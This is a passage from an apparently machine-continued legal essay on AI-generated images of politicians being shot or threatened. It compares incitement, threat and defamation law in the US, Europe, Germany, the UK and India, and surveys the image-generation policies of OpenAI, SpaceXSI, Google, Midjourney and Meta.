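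A threat does not need a date or a call to action. It is usually convincing because something in it shows that the sender knows the target and wants her to see the image. If a user generated a lifelike video of himself shooting a congresswoman at her real front door and emailed it to her office every week, he would be unlikely to succeed in defending it as satire. The blue dress in the videos sent to Caitlin Roper similarly suggested that the sender knew about her.

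A user might fake a recording, with a synthetic voice, in which a senator orders supporters to attack a polling station. The senator has incited nobody because he said nothing, but the user could be guilty of incitement if he sent the recording to people who were ready to obey and he wanted them to. Somebody who posted the same recording to mock the senator's rhetoric would lack that purpose, even if a few listeners took it seriously.

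### Whether the provider is liable

All of these crimes depend on what the speaker wanted or knew. The provider usually doesn't know what the user plans to do with the picture. It doesn't aim to cause an imminent crime, so it can't be guilty of incitement. It is also unlikely to make a true threat, since it delivers the picture to the user who asked for it, not to the target.

American courts have allowed such a claim against a publisher, but in unusual circumstances. Paladin Press sold *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a reader followed its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland in 1993. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the company for aiding and abetting murder. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its legal argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI provider is very unlikely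 to concede anything similar, and a picture of a senator with a gun doesn't give instructions for murder.

Civil suits are the more realistic risk. A provider may try to defend itself under Section 230, which covers only content that somebody else supplied and gives no protection against federal criminal charges. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the company behind an AI generator meets that definition. At the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and so may fall outside the protection. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

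Providers can argue that the user supplies the idea and the model is only a tool, like photo-editing software. In deciding whether Section 230 protects a service, courts often ask whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, a test associated with a 2008 appeals court ruling against the website Roommates.com. Providers have a better argument on this test for pictures made to order than for text. If the user typed "Senator X shoots a protester", the user made the false accusation, but the model added the realism that makes people believe it, so a court could rule either way. If the user asked only for the senator at a rally and the model added the gun, the accusation came from the company's own system, and Section 230 would be a weak defence.

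Even without Section 230, a victim of real violence would have to connect the provider to the attack. The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After a gunman from the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law that allows claims against those who knowingly give substantial assistance to terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongful act, in a way that helps it succeed. The companies had offered the same service to everyone and had no particular connection to the attack. In 2025 the Court took a similar view when Mexico sued American gun makers, ruling that it was not enough that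 the makers knew some dealers supplied criminals.

An image generator creates the image rather than just hosting it, which weakens the comparison with *Taamneh*, where the justices stressed how passive the platforms had been. The requirement of knowledge would still defeat most claims. The company would find it harder to argue that it lacked knowledge if police had warned it that a particular user was planning an attack and it kept making pictures of his intended victim for him, or if its own safety monitor had flagged the plan and staff had read the alert. Better monitoring can therefore increase both what a provider knows and its legal risk if it does nothing.

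Plaintiffs have had little success so far with defamation suits over AI output, most of which concern text. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about errors and he soon established that the story was false. She also found that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230, so the ruling leaves open whether that law protects AI companies from such suits.

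Other disputes have ended without a ruling on the main issue. In 2024, a federal court sent Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft to arbitration. Microsoft's search engine had confused him with a convicted terrorist. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the Capitol riot, and Meta settled in August 2025. He then sued Google over other false accusations. Starbuck said he had told Meta about the errors and that they continued. Such notice is the most promising way to prove actual malice against a company, since a model has no beliefs about whether its output is true and the company's staff rarely see it.

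Politicians have gotten faster results from complaints than from lawsuits. In the autumn of 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive because the company's model Gemma had generated a false rape allegation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its public testing site.

The senator would have a harder case over a picture made on request than Walters had over an invented allegation. The journalist might have believed ChatGPT, but the user who asked for a picture of the shooting knows that it never happened, so the provider deceives nobody by delivering it. The damage starts when the user posts the picture, so the senator would have to argue that the company is responsible for a publication it could foresee, and then prove actual malice. A single picture probably wouldn't support that claim. The claim would look stronger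 if the senator had already sent the company a dozen fakes of the same scene, with the company's watermark still visible, and the generator kept producing more.

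## Incitement in international and other national law

American law permits most praise of violence because, under *Brandenburg*, a state can punish advocacy only when the speaker intends to cause a crime that is imminent and likely. Many other countries have no such requirement, and some punish people merely for expressing approval of a killing. Posting an AI image that seems to celebrate a politician's murder is therefore legally riskier in Germany than in the United States.

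### Article 20 and the Rabat factors

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, binds more than 170 states. Article 19 protects freedom of expression and allows only restrictions that are set out in law and necessary to protect interests such as public order or the rights of others. Article 20 requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 doesn't require it to restrict speech protected by its constitution.

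The treaty doesn't explain how to recognise incitement. The *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which experts adopted in Morocco after regional workshops held by the UN human rights office, sets out six factors for doing so. It isn't binding, but courts and UN bodies use the factors. The first is context, meaning the political and social situation in which somebody speaks. The second is the speaker's standing, because an audience is more likely to follow a leader than a stranger. The third is intent, which requires more than carelessness, recklessness or merely passing on somebody else's words, as Media Defence's *Module 6* explains. The fourth, content and form, covers how direct and provocative the speech is, and its style. The fifth is extent, or how far the speech spreads. The last is the likelihood, including the imminence, of action against the target group.

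Under UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center, an expression is criminal only if it meets all six criteria. The test is deliberately demanding, since the Plan calls for a "high and solid" threshold and criminal penalties only as a last resort, according to the Asia Pacific Forum.

The Assam video of the chief minister shooting at two men in skull caps is the sort of case the Plan was written for. The context was a coming state election and a long dispute over Muslim migration. The speaker was the ruling party, the target was a religious group, and the captions left little doubt about who was being told to leave. Intent and likelihood would be harder to establish, because a prosecutor would have to show that the party wanted people to attack Muslims, or at least treat them with hostility, and that people probably would.

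If the man in the gunsights is targeted only as a politician, Article 20 doesn't apply, because politicians are not a national, racial or religious group. It could still apply if the picture attacks a politician for her religion or origin, as a fake execution of Ilhan Omar with an anti-Muslim caption would. In other cases, the Rabat Plan's six factors can be used only by analogy. They are still a useful checklist, since a party leader with millions of followers is more dangerous than an anonymous joker whoever the target is, but the treaty's duty to ban doesn't extend to these cases. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, holds that even heads of state are legitimate targets of criticism, so a government that cites the Plan to suppress pictures of its own leader is using it against its purpose.

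### Two images in Strasbourg

When the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg accepts a conviction, other countries don't have to punish the same thing.

On September 11, 2001, the cartoonist Denis Leroy gave the Basque weekly *Ekaitza* a drawing of the attack on the World Trade Center. The caption parodied a Sony advertising slogan. In Voorhoof's translation, it read: "We have all dreamt of it... Hamas did it". The magazine printed it two days later. French courts convicted Leroy of complicity in condoning terrorism and fined him 1,500 euros. He said he had meant to show the decline of American symbols and had not thought about the grief of the victims' families.

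In *Affaire Leroy c. France* (2008), the Strasbourg judges found that Leroy's conviction did not violate his freedom of expression. Law and Pluralism's *Leroy v. France* reports that they accepted that prosecuting people for condoning terrorism is especially delicate and that the language and general context matter. But they read the caption as solidarity with the attackers and approval of mass violence against civilians. The ECHR Blog's *Judgment on apology of terrorism* (2008) adds that they considered the timing, the possible effect in the politically sensitive Basque country and the reactions of readers, which the magazine had published. They thought the fine was not excessive. The evidence of danger was thin, though, because angry letters show that a drawing offended people but not that it might lead somebody to commit violence.

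The other image was a large photograph of Spain's king and queen. In September 2007 Enric Stern Taulats and Jaume Roura Capellera turned it upside down and set fire to it at a demonstration against the king's visit to Girona, a Catalan city, as Voorhoof describes. A Spanish court sentenced them to 15 months in prison for insulting the Crown, then replaced the sentence with a fine. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the conviction because it thought the burning incited hatred and violence against the monarchy, according to Fox News' *European court backs Spaniards who burned royal photo*.

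The Strasbourg judges unanimously disagreed with the convictions, according to their press release, *Violation of the freedom of expression of two persons convicted of burning* (2018). They saw the fire and the upside-down portrait as symbols clearly connected to criticism of the monarchy. The protest had not led to violence, and the pair had not meant it to. The judges also objected that the two men could have gone to prison if they had not paid their fines.

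The cases came out differently mainly because Leroy approved of a real massacre while rescuers were still searching for bodies, whereas the Girona protesters approved of no crime. Someone comparing only the pictures might expect the opposite results, since Leroy's showed buildings and the protesters burned a portrait of a living man. The same judges might well have accepted a fine if the protesters had burned the portrait the day after an assassination attempt on the king, with a caption regretting that it had failed.

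*Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015) sets out the Court's method more fully. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, had called the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at events in Switzerland, and Swiss courts convicted him of racial discrimination. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel, reviewed earlier cases on speech that allegedly stirs up or justifies violence or hatred. In those cases, the Court had asked whether the political or social background was tense, whether the words, fairly read in context, were a direct or indirect call for violence or a justification of it, and whether the way the speaker put them could lead to harm. These factors together decide the case. Perinçek won by ten votes to seven, partly because there was no heightened tension in Switzerland and he had not called for hatred or violence.

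Unlike *Brandenburg*, this method doesn't require an imminent crime, and justifying violence can count as much as calling for it. Humour is not always a defence. In *Z.B. v. France* (2021), a man had given his three-year-old nephew, whose name was Jihad, a T-shirt with the words "I am a bomb" and the boy's real birthday, September 11. The child wore it to nursery school a few months after a gunman had murdered children at a Jewish school in Toulouse. The uncle argued that the shirt was a joke, but the Court accepted his suspended prison sentence and a fine of 4,000 euros. Strasbourg Observers (2021) calls the judgment a continuation, "if not replication", of *Leroy*. The judgment arguably goes further than *Leroy*, since hardly anyone saw the shirt.

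### Germany

Section 111 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who publicly calls on others to commit a crime, even if the crime isn't imminent. If somebody obeys, the caller faces the same penalty as a person who instigated the crime directly. If nobody does, the maximum is five years in prison.

Shortly before the federal election of September 2021, the small neo-Nazi party Der III. Weg put up green posters reading "Hang the Greens!" in Bavaria and Saxony. Smaller text underneath urged people to advertise the party's movement with posters in its colours, which are also green. In *Fertigung und Aufhängung eines Plakats mit dem großformatigen Schriftzug "HÄNGT DIE GRÜNEN!"* (2023), a Munich regional court convicted the party's chairman of incitement to crime, incitement to hatred and approval of crimes, and fined him 8,400 euros. The court treated the smaller text as an excuse, because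 the slogan filled half the poster and nobody speaks of posters as "the Greens". As far as the court knew, no one had acted on the slogan. The case then went to Bavaria's highest criminal court. The ruling is relevant to pictures because, by its reasoning, a harmless second meaning doesn't protect the maker if it is plainly there only to give him a defence.

Section 140 goes further and makes it a crime to publicly approve of certain serious offences, including murder and dangerous assault, in a way suited to disturbing the public peace. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Until 2021 the section applied only if somebody had committed or attempted the offence. Parliament dropped that condition because people on social media were welcoming future attacks without threatening anyone directly. Its example was a commenter who says that somebody ought to make the author of a political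 post "a head shorter".

The Bavarian high court interpreted the new version narrowly in *Restriktive Auslegung des § 140 Nr. 2 GG im Licht der Meinungsfreiheit* (2024). Under a YouTube report about climate protesters who had glued themselves to a road, a man had written that drivers should just run them over. A local court fined him 2,000 euros, but a regional court acquitted him, believing that he was venting and expected readers to see that. The high court let the acquittal stand. It admitted that his comment resembled the lawmakers' example, but held that treating such phrases as automatically criminal would violate free speech. Plainly unserious remarks don't disturb the public peace. If a remark has several plausible meanings and one of them is lawful, the court must acquit. A conviction also requires that the speaker at least accepted the possibility that people would take his words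 as approval.

The best-known recent defendant is the satirist Sebastian Hotz, who posts as El Hotzo. Hours after a gunman wounded Trump in July 2024, Hotz asked on X what Trump had in common with the last bus, and answered, "Unfortunately just missed." He added that he found it "absolutely fantastic when fascists die". German courts apply section 140 to approval of crimes committed abroad, a practice that Verfassungsblog's *Tat und Territorium* (2025) criticises as a break with the law's history. Prosecutors sought a fine of 6,000 euros, but the trial judge acquitted him in July 2025 because such clearly satirical posts would move nobody to violence, according to Newsday (2025). Berlin's highest court upheld the acquittal on March 27, 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *Appeals court acquits German comedian over tasteless Trump assassination ‘jokes’* (2026).

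The first post is recognisably a joke. The second is much less so, and it is almost exactly what the statute forbids. Hotz's reputation as a comedian probably helped him, and an unknown person who posted the same sentence might have fared worse. The case of Leroy, a cartoonist, was similar enough to show that a country may punish this kind of speech but does not have to.

Police nevertheless recorded 2,332 cases under section 140 in 2025, up from 148 in 2020, according to Weiss and Rostalski (2026), in *§ 140 StGB im Spiegel obergerichtlicher Rechtsprechung*. Convictions are much rarer, but rose from 15 in 2020 to 171 in 2023. Much of the increase probably comes from statements supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. Images can also lead to detention. In one Hamburg case, a man spent time in pre-trial detention over posts that combined the pro-war "Z" symbol with collages and text.

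Weiss and Rostalski doubt that the offence is legitimate. Its usual justification is that praise creates a climate in which similar crimes flourish. They think praise addressed to the general public is unlikely to produce imitators, though praise at a meeting of extremists might. The experiment on populist attacks that included German participants supports their doubt, since it found only a marginal rise in support for violence. Two other German criminal lawyers, Claus Roxin and Luís Greco, defend the section by arguing that if the state tolerates such praise, people will doubt that it can protect them and will restrict what they do. This is the better argument for applying the section to AI pictures that show politicians being murdered. A local councillor who sees hundreds of strangers applaud her fake execution may well give up her seat, even if none of them would attack her.

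Section 131 of the German Criminal Code bans distributing content that shows cruel or inhuman violence against people in a way that glorifies it, plays it down or offends human dignity. The violence can be fictional, and the maximum sentence is one year in prison. The section covers violence against "humanoid beings" as well as people because the Constitutional Court ruled in 1992, in a case about the horror film *The Evil Dead*, that the older wording did not cover zombies. Making such content in order to distribute it is also an offence, so a user could break the law before posting anything. But the section exempts news reporting, and courts understand cruelty as severe suffering inflicted by a merciless person, so an image of a single bloodless gunshot would probably not qualify.

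Section 126 of the German Criminal Code punishes threats of murder and other serious crimes if the threats could disturb the public peace. It also punishes knowingly pretending that such a crime is about to happen. A faked recording in which a minister orders an attack on a polling station could therefore be an offence even if its maker did not want anyone to obey.

### The United Kingdom

The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it a crime in England and Wales to do something capable of encouraging an offence with the intention of encouraging it. The encouraged offence doesn't have to happen soon, or at all. But a person doesn't intend to encourage a crime merely because that effect was foreseeable. Soliciting murder is a much older crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Juries convicted several men of it for calling for killings at a 2006 London protest against Danish cartoons of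 the prophet Muhammad. Chants calling for the killing of Danes in general were specific enough to count as soliciting murder.

Approving of violence can be a crime in the UK when the violence is terrorism. The Terrorism Act 2006 bans publishing statements that the public is likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism, if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it. Images without words count as statements. Glorifying a terrorist act counts as encouragement if people could reasonably infer that they should copy it in present circumstances. Not every murder is terrorism, but the definition includes serious violence meant to influence a government and advance a political cause, which describes many assassinations.

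The threatening-communications offence, in section 181 of the Online Safety Act 2023, has applied since January 31, 2024. A person commits it by sending a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm, if he intends somebody who encounters it to fear that the threat will be carried out or is reckless about that. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The sender doesn't have to be the person who would attack, so the argument Comey's lawyers made about the seashells would be much weaker in an English court.

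In *Chambers v. DPP* (2012), the High Court in England quashed a conviction for a joke under an older law against "menacing" messages. Snow had closed Robin Hood Airport near Doncaster in January 2010, and Paul Chambers, who was due to fly from there, tweeted that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out or he would blow it "sky high". An airport manager found the tweet days later, and the airport told the police even though it judged the threat not credible. Magistrates convicted Chambers. The High Court held that a message is not menacing if it creates no fear in the people likely to see it, and that someone who means a message as a joke, even a bad one, is unlikely to have the required state of mind. It also said the law does not prohibit satire or rude comment.

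*Chambers* doesn't protect every sender who says he was joking. The tweet in that case was an exaggerated message to the sender's followers, and it frightened nobody. A realistic video of an MP dying on her doorstep, emailed to her office, would frighten most people, as the sender would know.

### India

India's constitution allows reasonable restrictions on speech to protect public order or prevent incitement to an offence, among other purposes. The Supreme Court has long required a close connection between the speech and the danger. In *S. Rangarajan v. P. Jagjivan Ram* (1989), a case about a film, it compared the necessary link to "a spark in a powder keg". This standard is less exact than the American imminence requirement, and lower courts and police often ignore it.

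In *Imran Pratapgarhi v. State of Gujarat*, decided on March 28, 2025, India's Supreme Court quashed a criminal case against a member of parliament for the opposition Congress party. Pratapgarhi had posted a video of himself at a mass wedding in Gujarat, with a poem playing in the background that begins by addressing people who thirst for blood. Police registered a case against him for promoting enmity between groups, among other offences, and the state's High Court refused to quash it. The Supreme Court found that the poem urged people to meet injustice with love and had nothing to do with religion.

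The judgment matters for other cases because it sets out how officials should assess speech. They must judge its effect by the standards of reasonable, strong-minded people, not those of insecure people who see every criticism as a threat. The offence of promoting enmity, in section 196 of the criminal code that replaced the colonial one in 2024, requires a guilty intention. For alleged speech offences that carry between three and seven years in prison, police should normally hold a preliminary inquiry first to see whether there is a case. The judges included satire and stand-up comedy among the forms of expression that deserve protection.

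The judgment doesn't settle the case of a picture of a shooting, which is much harder than that of a poem about love. Section 196 would fit the Assam video fairly well, since the video sets one religious community against another. For a threat to one politician, the relevant offence is criminal intimidation under section 351, which requires an intention to cause alarm or to force somebody to act. A threat of death can bring up to seven years in prison. Somebody who urges others to kill the politician may be guilty of abetting murder. Indian law has no general offence of approving of crimes.

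### One picture under each law

The rules differ most on whether approval alone is enough. The United States is in the table for comparison.

| Jurisdiction | Required intent | Must the crime be imminent? | Is approval alone enough? | How humour counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20, read with the Rabat factors | Intent to incite; recklessness is not enough | It is part of the likelihood factor | No | As part of content and form |
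| European Court of Human Rights | No fixed rule; judges weigh the speaker's aim with the context | No | States may punish approval of real terrorism | Strong protection, but not for a joke that sides with killers |
| Germany | Accepting the possibility that people will see a call or approval | No | Yes, for listed crimes, if it could disturb the public peace | Plainly unserious remarks are lawful; real ambiguity favours the speaker |
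| United Kingdom (England and Wales) | Intent for encouraging crime; recklessness for threats and for encouraging terrorism | No | Only for terrorism, if people would infer that they should copy it | A joke that frightens nobody is not a threat |
| India | Intent to promote enmity, cause alarm or instigate a crime | A close link to disorder | Generally no | Judged as a reasonable, strong-minded person would see it |
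| United States | Intent for incitement; recklessness for threats | Yes for incitement, no for threats | No | Protects hyperbole |

Suppose someone generates a photorealistic picture of a party leader shooting his kneeling rival in the back of the head. Both men are alive, and no such shooting took place. An anonymous account posts the picture with the caption "finally".

In the United States, the post is not incitement, because the poster urges nobody to act. It is probably not a true threat either, because the poster doesn't announce any plan to act. Article 20 doesn't apply unless the picture targets the rival for his religion or ethnicity.

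The poster faces the greatest legal risk in Germany. Section 140 requires only that he outline the main features of the crime, and a picture of one named man executing another does that better than "a head shorter". But "finally" has two plausible readings. A supporter of the leader would mean that he is glad about the killing, while an opponent might be imitating such a supporter to say that the leader has always wanted to kill his critics. If the court can't rule out the second reading, it has to acquit. The account's other posts or the audience could settle the matter, since the word would mean something different on a satire page than in a chat group of armed extremists. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *Öffentliches Billigen von Völkerrechtsverbrechen und anderen Straftaten* quotes a legal commentary according to which courts should consider how widely a statement spread,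 whom it addressed and the mood in society.

If Germany convicted the person who posted the image, the European Court of Human Rights might find that the conviction violated freedom of expression. The word "Finally" resembles "we have all dreamt of it" in *Leroy v. France*, but Leroy was applauding real deaths. Unless the country is already tense, an invented execution is closer to the burning of the king's portrait, which the court protected in *Stern Taulats and Roura Capellera v. Spain*.

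An English prosecutor would have trouble proving that the person who posted the picture meant to encourage murder. The terrorism offence would also be difficult to prove. Although the picture glorifies a political killing, the killer is a party leader, and ordinary viewers would not easily infer that they should copy him. If someone sent the picture to the rival himself, the only question would be whether the sender was at least reckless about making him fear for his life. An Indian court would also take a picture sent to the rival more seriously than a public post, but it would need proof that the sender meant to alarm him.

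The timing of the post could matter as much as the country. If it went up the morning after a gunman had wounded the rival, "finally" would read as approval of a real attempt. A German prosecutor would no longer need the 2021 amendment, and the comparison with Leroy would be hard to avoid. Hotz's acquittal would help the poster only if viewers could tell that he was joking, and one word under a realistic picture gives little sign of that.

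## What the companies' rules say

The First Amendment restricts governments, so an American company may refuse to make a satirical picture that no court would punish. It is nearly as free to make one. Whether anyone can generate the picture of the senator shooting a protester therefore depends first on a few sentences in the company's rules.

The companies' rules are spread over several kinds of document. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and customers who break it can lose their accounts. A system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model, describes what the company tries to stop the model from producing. Terms of service and help pages add more rules. These documents sometimes conflict, even within one company, and companies rarely publish the detailed instructions that their staff use to train and test models.

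### OpenAI's changes of course

OpenAI built filters into its older image generators, the DALL·E series, that were meant to block any picture of a public figure, whether a user requested a senator with a gun or a senator cutting a ribbon.

In March 2025 OpenAI put a more capable image generator, based on its GPT-4o model, inside ChatGPT and dropped its block on images of adult public figures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new policy, which treated these figures like any other adult in an uploaded photograph and refused only pictures that broke the company's rules on violence, hateful imagery, erotic content and similar material. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI expected the change to help "educational, historical, satirical and political speech".

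The addendum also said the model could generally depict violence in "artistic, creative or fictional contexts", but that OpenAI aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent images "in certain contexts", which it did not list. The rule would probably have allowed a pen drawing of the senator firing at a protester. It is less clear whether it would have allowed a lifelike version without blood, which would be photorealistic but not graphic. OpenAI also admitted that users could bully someone with images whose meaning only the victim would recognise. The blue dress in the videos sent to Caitlin Roper fits this description. OpenAI asked people to report such cases.

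Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), published in the week of the launch. She described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower effort to prevent real-world harm. She thought that employees of an AI lab should not decide what other people may create, partly because users kept finding good uses that the staff had not imagined. She also objected that when staff ask whether better memes are worth having if somebody could use them to hurt people, the hypothetical worst case always outweighs small everyday pleasures. In her view, refusing seems harmless because nobody notices the jokes and ideas it prevents.

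Jang conceded that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted are hard to separate when the images show public figures. OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" for protection, so it created the opt-out list and let anyone the model could depict decide for themselves.

Her point about unseen drawbacks is a good one, and it applies to political cartoons at least as well as to memes, but it gives much weaker support to the opt-out list. If lab employees shouldn't decide which jokes people may make about a senator, it is odd to let the senator decide. The list also helps only people whom the model can draw from a name. A reader asked under the post what "normal" people could do, and the list would not help someone like the unknown protester in the picture.

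OpenAI's July 2025 guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, barred users from editing a picture of any real person without explicit consent. A user could therefore get a scene showing a senator by typing his name, but broke the rules by uploading his photograph and asking for the same scene. The distinction makes little sense for politicians, but it reasonably gives private people some protection, since a user usually needs a photograph to make a recognisable picture of one.

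OpenAI chose a much stricter rule for video. Sora 2, its video generator released in the autumn of 2025, blocked public figures unless they had signed up for a feature first called "cameo" and later "characters". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that people who signed up recorded their own face and voice, chose who could use them, and could see and delete every video in which they appeared, including other users' drafts. The senator could have appeared only if he had given the user permission to use his face, and then under extra restrictions. OpenAI said its rules for Sora were stricter than those for still images because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound. The experiments on fake scandals give only mixed support for this reasoning.

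The block protected only the living at first. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate called disrespectful, and in October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of him. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025), the company acknowledged the free speech case for depicting historical figures but held that the person or the family should have the final say over a likeness. Three days later it announced further rules for Sora after complaints from Hollywood studios and actors' unions, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Under Jang's earlier opt-out list, public figures had to ask for their likenesses to be blocked, whereas Sora blocked them by default.

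OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026. Its image generator stayed open, so people can still ask it for politicians.

### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. They ban using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A copy stored a year earlier contains the same clause. The November revision mainly concerned training other models on OpenAI's output, protections for children and high-stakes uses.

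The clause has two conditions, a lack of consent and a risk of confusion. An obvious drawing of a senator with a gun meets only the first, so this rule doesn't prohibit it, but a photorealistic picture meets both. The user's motive doesn't matter, as under the EU's definition of a deepfake, and the word "could" means that the picture doesn't have to fool anybody. If the senator's own staff ordered the picture to make him look tough, he would have consented, but the protester would not have.

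Several other bans in the same document could still apply to the picture. Customers may not use the service for threats, harassment or defamation, for violence, or for "political campaigning". The campaigning ban applies whatever a picture shows, so the Assam party office would have broken it by using OpenAI's tools to make its video of the chief minister shooting at two men, even with the guns removed. A citizen who makes a cartoon about a politician is not obviously campaigning, but he may be if he posts it the week before an election and urges people to vote against the politician.

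The policies contain no exception for satire, and they don't mention the opt-out list. OpenAI's system cards also don't consider satire when they discuss politics. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, warns that greater realism could allow "more convincing deepfakes", including political ones, and states that such images violate the usage policies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, repeats the warning. It also has a catch-all category of things to guard against, including fabricated or compromising depictions of real people and religious satire, although OpenAI had cited satire as a reason to loosen its rules a year and a half earlier.

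OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain the strictest wording. Customers may not use the image and video features to reproduce anyone's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights". Read literally, this rules out caricaturing a politician without consent, because a caricature needs a likeness. But the section defines those features as the models' ability to take images and videos as input, so OpenAI may mean the rule to cover only uploaded photographs, as the 2025 guidance did. The terms also take precedence if they conflict with the rest of a customer's agreement. A cautious satirist who read all the rules would have reason to think that OpenAI could close his account for a drawing its own generator made.

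### SpaceXSI, Google and Midjourney

SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes Grok, which produced an image of Obama holding a knife to Biden in 2024. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect that January, let people use the service "as you see fit" so long as they obeyed the law, did no harm and respected the safeguards. It banned defaming people, violating their right of publicity (their control over the commercial use of their identity) and misleading others about where an image came from.

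SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, is much more specific about likenesses. It bans deceptively impersonating a real person, depicting someone in a defamatory manner, and "portraying them in a false light". It also bans fabricating evidence and removing watermarks. The company probably added some of these rules because of the scandal around New Year 2026, when Grok undressed women in photographs at users' request, since the list starts with a ban on doing that.

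False light is a term from American privacy law. In states that recognise the claim, a person can sue over a publication that gives a false and highly offensive impression of him, even if it doesn't damage his reputation. The term could matter a great deal for satire, for which SpaceXSI's policy makes no exception. A lawyer would say that none is needed, because a picture that nobody takes as fact gives no false impression, and courts have applied the same protections for parody to false light as to defamation. But to an ordinary reader, any picture of a politician doing something he never did puts him in a false light. A moderator who reads the rule that way could remove nearly everything that made the generator famous.

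The SpaceXSI policy is the loosest of the American ones on violence. It bans "promoting critically harming human life" but has no rule against depicting such harm. A gory cartoon of the senator would be acceptable unless it encouraged an attack. A realistic version might break the company's rules even if it were bloodless.

Google's rules depend more on the user's purpose. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans impersonating someone without disclosing it and making misleading claims about democratic processes, but in both cases only if the user does it "in order to deceive". A satirical magazine that asks for the senator's picture would not break these rules, while a hoaxer who asks for the same picture would. The policy also prohibits "the insulting of others", which, read literally, would cover most political satire.

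Under the policy, Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This language was new in the December 2024 revision, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Satire would presumably count as art, though the policy doesn't name it. Exceptions are entirely at Google's discretion, so users have no right to one.

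Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* cover what the chatbot should produce, whatever the user wants. They rule out "sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", along with calls to attack, injure or kill anyone. They also rule out false information that endangers people's safety, such as "inaccurate news about ongoing violence". A fake photograph of the senator firing into a crowd would fit that example well during a riot but poorly when there is no unrest. Google says that context matters and that Gemini will sometimes break the guidelines. None of these rules bars images of living politicians, although Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page gives using someone's image without consent as an example of a privacy violation that the company looks for.

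Midjourney, an independent image generator, has the strictest wording on violence. Its *Community Guidelines* ban gore, which they define to include "images of shooting or bombing someone". That rules out the senator's picture in any style, even a crude cartoon. The guidelines also prohibit images of real people that "could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm", and "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". Users may not make images for political campaigns or to influence an election. The rules apply even to images that nobody else sees, and a prompt that passes the automatic filter may still break them.

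In a post that the Washington Post reported and Boucher quotes, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, defended limits on satire in China by saying that Chinese people's access to the tool was "more important than your ability to generate satire". In March 2024 Midjourney began blocking pictures of Biden and Trump ahead of the American election. Nover reports in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that Holz told users "I don't really care about political speech" and that he did not want to spend his time policing it. Even a request for the two men shaking hands produced an error message. The current guidelines don't name any politician, but their ban on inflammatory images of public figures still lets the company block any politician who becomes troublesome.

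### Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes less about what its image generator may draw. Its help page says users can generate images of "certain public figures" but doesn't list them. Meta also applies its Community Standards to conversations with its AI, although it wrote them for people's posts rather than AI-generated images. For some years, those standards have allowed some satire that would otherwise break the rules, provided that it mocks or criticises the offensive element.

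In August 2025, Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of internal AI standards that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that the standards let the AI show adults being punched or kicked, but not death or gore. If a request went too far, staff could accept a milder substitute. For example, if a user asked for an image of a man disembowelling a woman, the model could show him threatening her with a chainsaw instead. The standards also allowed false content about a living person if a disclaimer said it was untrue, and gave the example of an invented story about a British royal having a sexually transmitted infection. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it was revising the standards, but did not release the new version.

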